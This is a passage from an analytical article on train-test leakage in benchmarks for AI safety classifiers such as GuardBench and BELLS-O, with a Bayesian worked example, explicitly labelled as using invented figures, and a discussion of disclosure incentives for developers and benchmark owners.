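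GuardBench, from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has no apparent tie to a vendor. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that the company's models took six of the top ten places, with a best score of 86% against 82% for the nearest competitor. Inkit Padhi of IBM said the models had done well "on benchmarks we hadn't tested them on".

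That can't be true of all 40 datasets. Padhi and colleagues had already reported results on five of them, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and HarmBench. They had also trained Granite Guardian on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection that is the source of some BeaverTails prompts. This doesn't mean that IBM trained on test items. IBM chose the final version by its error on separate validation data, which limits how much it could have benefited from seeing benchmark scores. Padhi and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't account for any train-test overlap in the competing models.

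GuardBench's leaderboard doesn't mark prior exposure. It gives averages for six groups of texts, so readers can't remove the datasets that IBM had already used. Four of the groups are German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts, each with about as many prompts as the English group. If these are translations of the English prompts, exposure to an English prompt could affect five of the six averages.

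BELLS-O has the clearest statement of independence. Waibl and colleagues say that none of them is a guardrail vendor, and they declare no competing interests and a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, mostly on prompts they assembled themselves, and released the data to approved users.

They also found and declared a leak in their own benchmark. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful content and beat the other systems by a wide margin. The researchers had used another Mistral-based model to write some of the prompts, and suspected that the small model was detecting the related model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase 380 harmful prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. If the percentages refer to the 1,100 harmful prompts, the small model missed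 about 33 more, equivalent to about 9% of the 380 paraphrased prompts.

Waibl and colleagues don't report which prompts the 17 developers had already seen. By their figures, about 420 of the 1,100 harmful prompts come from public datasets, and 300 are hand-written. Comparing each system's recall on these two groups would roughly indicate exposure, although the groups may also differ in difficulty.

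| Benchmark | Tie to a tested product | Declared about prior access | Not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINT | The owner's detector ranks first | No direct training on the inputs | Use in tuning; training on the same attack database |
| CircleGuardBench | Released with the owner's two models | Nothing | Staff access to the prompts and the jailbreak generator |
| Artificial Analysis | NVIDIA is a partner and its models took the test | Nothing | Overlap with training data; NVIDIA's contribution |
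| GuardBench | None apparent | Nothing | Developers' earlier use of the datasets |
| BELLS-O | None, according to its creators | A leak through the text generator, and the correction | Developers' exposure to the public prompts |

Independent testing doesn't determine which labels are right. On BELLS-O's prompt-injection sets, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. On the jailbreak sets, it wrongly flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request written in jailbreak language as harmless because they are testing for harmful intent. Lakera defines its jailbreak category by the presence of jailbreak instructions, so PINT might count the same flag as correct. A buyer has to decide which definition fits its product before comparing the scores.

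### A worked example

Suppose a buyer considers a classifier good if it catches at least 90% of unseen harmful prompts of the kind in a benchmark, and poor otherwise. Before seeing a score, the buyer thinks a particular classifier has a 30% chance of being good. The developer then reports a high score, meaning a recall of 92% or more. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Chance that a good classifier scores high | Chance that a poor classifier scores high |
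|---|---|---|
| Exposure doesn't affect the score | 70% | 5% |
| Exposure inflates the score | 95% | 60% |

The 60% may not be too pessimistic. One classifier in Young's tests flagged about 90% of the public harmful prompts but only about a third of the new ones, whatever the cause of the difference.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A 30% chance that a classifier is good equals odds of 3 to 7. A high score multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that score from a good classifier divided by the chance from a poor one. For a blind test, the ratio is 70%/5% = 14. The new odds are 14 × 3/7, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

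Usually the buyer doesn't know whether exposure inflated the score. If q is the probability that it did, the ratio is

(0.70 + 0.25q) / (0.05 + 0.55q)

| What the buyer knows | q | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the classifier is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test was fully blind | 0% | 14 | 86% |
| Partial exposure, with a high score on the unexposed items | 15% | 5.6 | 70% |
| Partial exposure, with only a high total | 50% | 2.5 | 52% |
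| Nothing, because the developer is silent | 30% | 3.6 | 61% |

The 15% in the second row allows for the possibility that exposure also helped with the unexposed items. The 50% in the third row is meant for a large leak. A leak of 20 items in 1,000 can raise the total by at most 2 points unless it also affected other items, so q should be much lower for a leak that small. The 30% for silence is a guess at the share of silent developers whose scores are inflated.

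A small doubt about blindness greatly reduces the ratio. Raising q from 0% to 15% cuts it from 14 to 5.6, because poor classifiers rarely score high on a blind test. With q at 15%, inflated scores account for about two thirds of their high scores.

The buyer's starting confidence also matters. A buyer who started at 60%, perhaps because the classifier had done well on the buyer's own data, would reach 95% after a blind result and 79% after a result with a declared leak and only a total reported.

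### Why honest developers can look worse

In the table, the buyer's confidence is 52% when a developer declares exposure and reports only a total score, compared with 61% when the developer says nothing about exposure. A developer that declares exposure can do better than silence by also publishing a high score on the unexposed items, which raises the buyer's confidence to 70%. It can't do this if the labelling policy leaked.

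A common-sense reply is that buyers should treat silence as exposure. Developers with blind results would then have a reason to declare them. That would make the remaining silent developers more suspect, so those with small leaks would also gain by declaring, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose it raises q for silent developers from 30% to 80%. A high score from a silent developer then leaves the buyer at 44%, compared with 52% if the developer declares a leak and reports only a total, so declaring becomes the better choice.

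Treating classifiers as exposed to the test material when their developers declare nothing works only if enough developers declare. At present, developers normally say nothing, even about training data. *TRACE* lists eight classifiers from Meta, Google and OpenAI whose training data is wholly or partly "in-house". If no developer in a comparison declares, treating every classifier as exposed makes all the scores less credible but doesn't change the ranking, and the first developer to declare a leak is still at a disadvantage.

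Accepting the reply would also penalize companies and evaluators for what they don't know or can't disclose. A small company that builds on another company's language model may be able to declare only that it doesn't know. An evaluator may know but be unable to say so, as Epoch was until OpenAI gave permission.

Third, buyers can't easily check a declaration of "none found". If a developer loses trust by staying silent but not by declaring "none found", it does best by running a weak search and reporting that it found nothing. HiveTraceLab searched thoroughly and, as a result, marked half of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's scores in its main table. A buyer who compared marks without comparing search methods would favour the developer that had searched less carefully.

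Benchmark owners can change this more easily than buyers can. Before listing a score, an owner can ask every developer the same questions, including how the developer searched for leaked test material, and print "not declared" beside the scores of those that don't answer. Some developers will answer if asked, as Zhang and colleagues found when their outreach led three more companies to qualify.

### Void the result, discount it, or distrust the test

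Some researchers would throw out any result affected by leakage. Sculley and colleagues come close to this position. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model, because careful teams have repeatedly missed leaks and nobody can be sure how far a leak has spread. A strict rule also prevents developers from arguing that their own leak was harmless.

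Sculley and colleagues propose instead to test many systems at once on new material. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a programming competition, froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on problems that had arisen in the meantime. A classifier competition could freeze 30 classifiers, collect new harmful and harmless prompts, and run them all on an isolated computer. But a classifier released the following month would need another new test, and its score wouldn't be directly comparable with those of the first 30. Sculley and colleagues also have an interest in the proposal, since Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs such competitions.

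The strict rule discards useful evidence if it is applied to every past result. Voiding a score returns the buyer to the initial 30%. In the example, even a score that exposure has certainly inflated leaves the buyer at 40%, because good classifiers still score high more often than poor ones. That difference is small, but it is much larger for a leak of 20 items in 1,000. The rule also gives developers a strong reason not to disclose such a leak.

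The second position is that developers should declare leakage and readers should discount the score. This makes the best use of the evidence when the exposed items are known and the rest are plausibly unaffected. It works poorly when the labelling policy has leaked or the developer has tuned repeatedly on the scores, because readers then mostly have to guess the size of the discount. In those cases the strict rule of voiding the result is closer to right, and the owner should test again with new prompts. Both rules depend on the developer's honesty, because somebody has to report the leak before anyone can discount or void the result.

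A third view is that private tests deserve little trust, however blind they are, because nobody else can reproduce them. FrontierMath is good evidence for this. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By then, many scores had been public for more than a year. A perfectly blind safety benchmark could still have wrong labels and rank classifiers in the wrong order, and outsiders couldn't find the mistakes without seeing the prompts.

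Sculley and colleagues accept that private tests are not reproducible but would still choose protection from leakage over reproducibility. Restricted access can partly provide both. BELLS-O gives approved users access to its data, and Lakera considers requests for access to PINT. Anyone given access can check the labels, but owners should prefer reviewers who don't build classifiers, and should publish a list of everyone who has had access.

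Buyers can also look for agreement between benchmarks with different owners. In the worked example, a high score from a silent developer has a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Two such scores on unrelated benchmarks would have a combined ratio of about 13 and raise the buyer's probability from 30% to 85%, almost as much as one blind result would. This holds only if exposure to one benchmark doesn't make exposure to the other more likely. Many guardrail benchmarks draw on the same public collections. CircleGuardBench, GuardBench and BELLS-O all include HarmBench prompts, so a classifier trained on those prompts could score well on all three.
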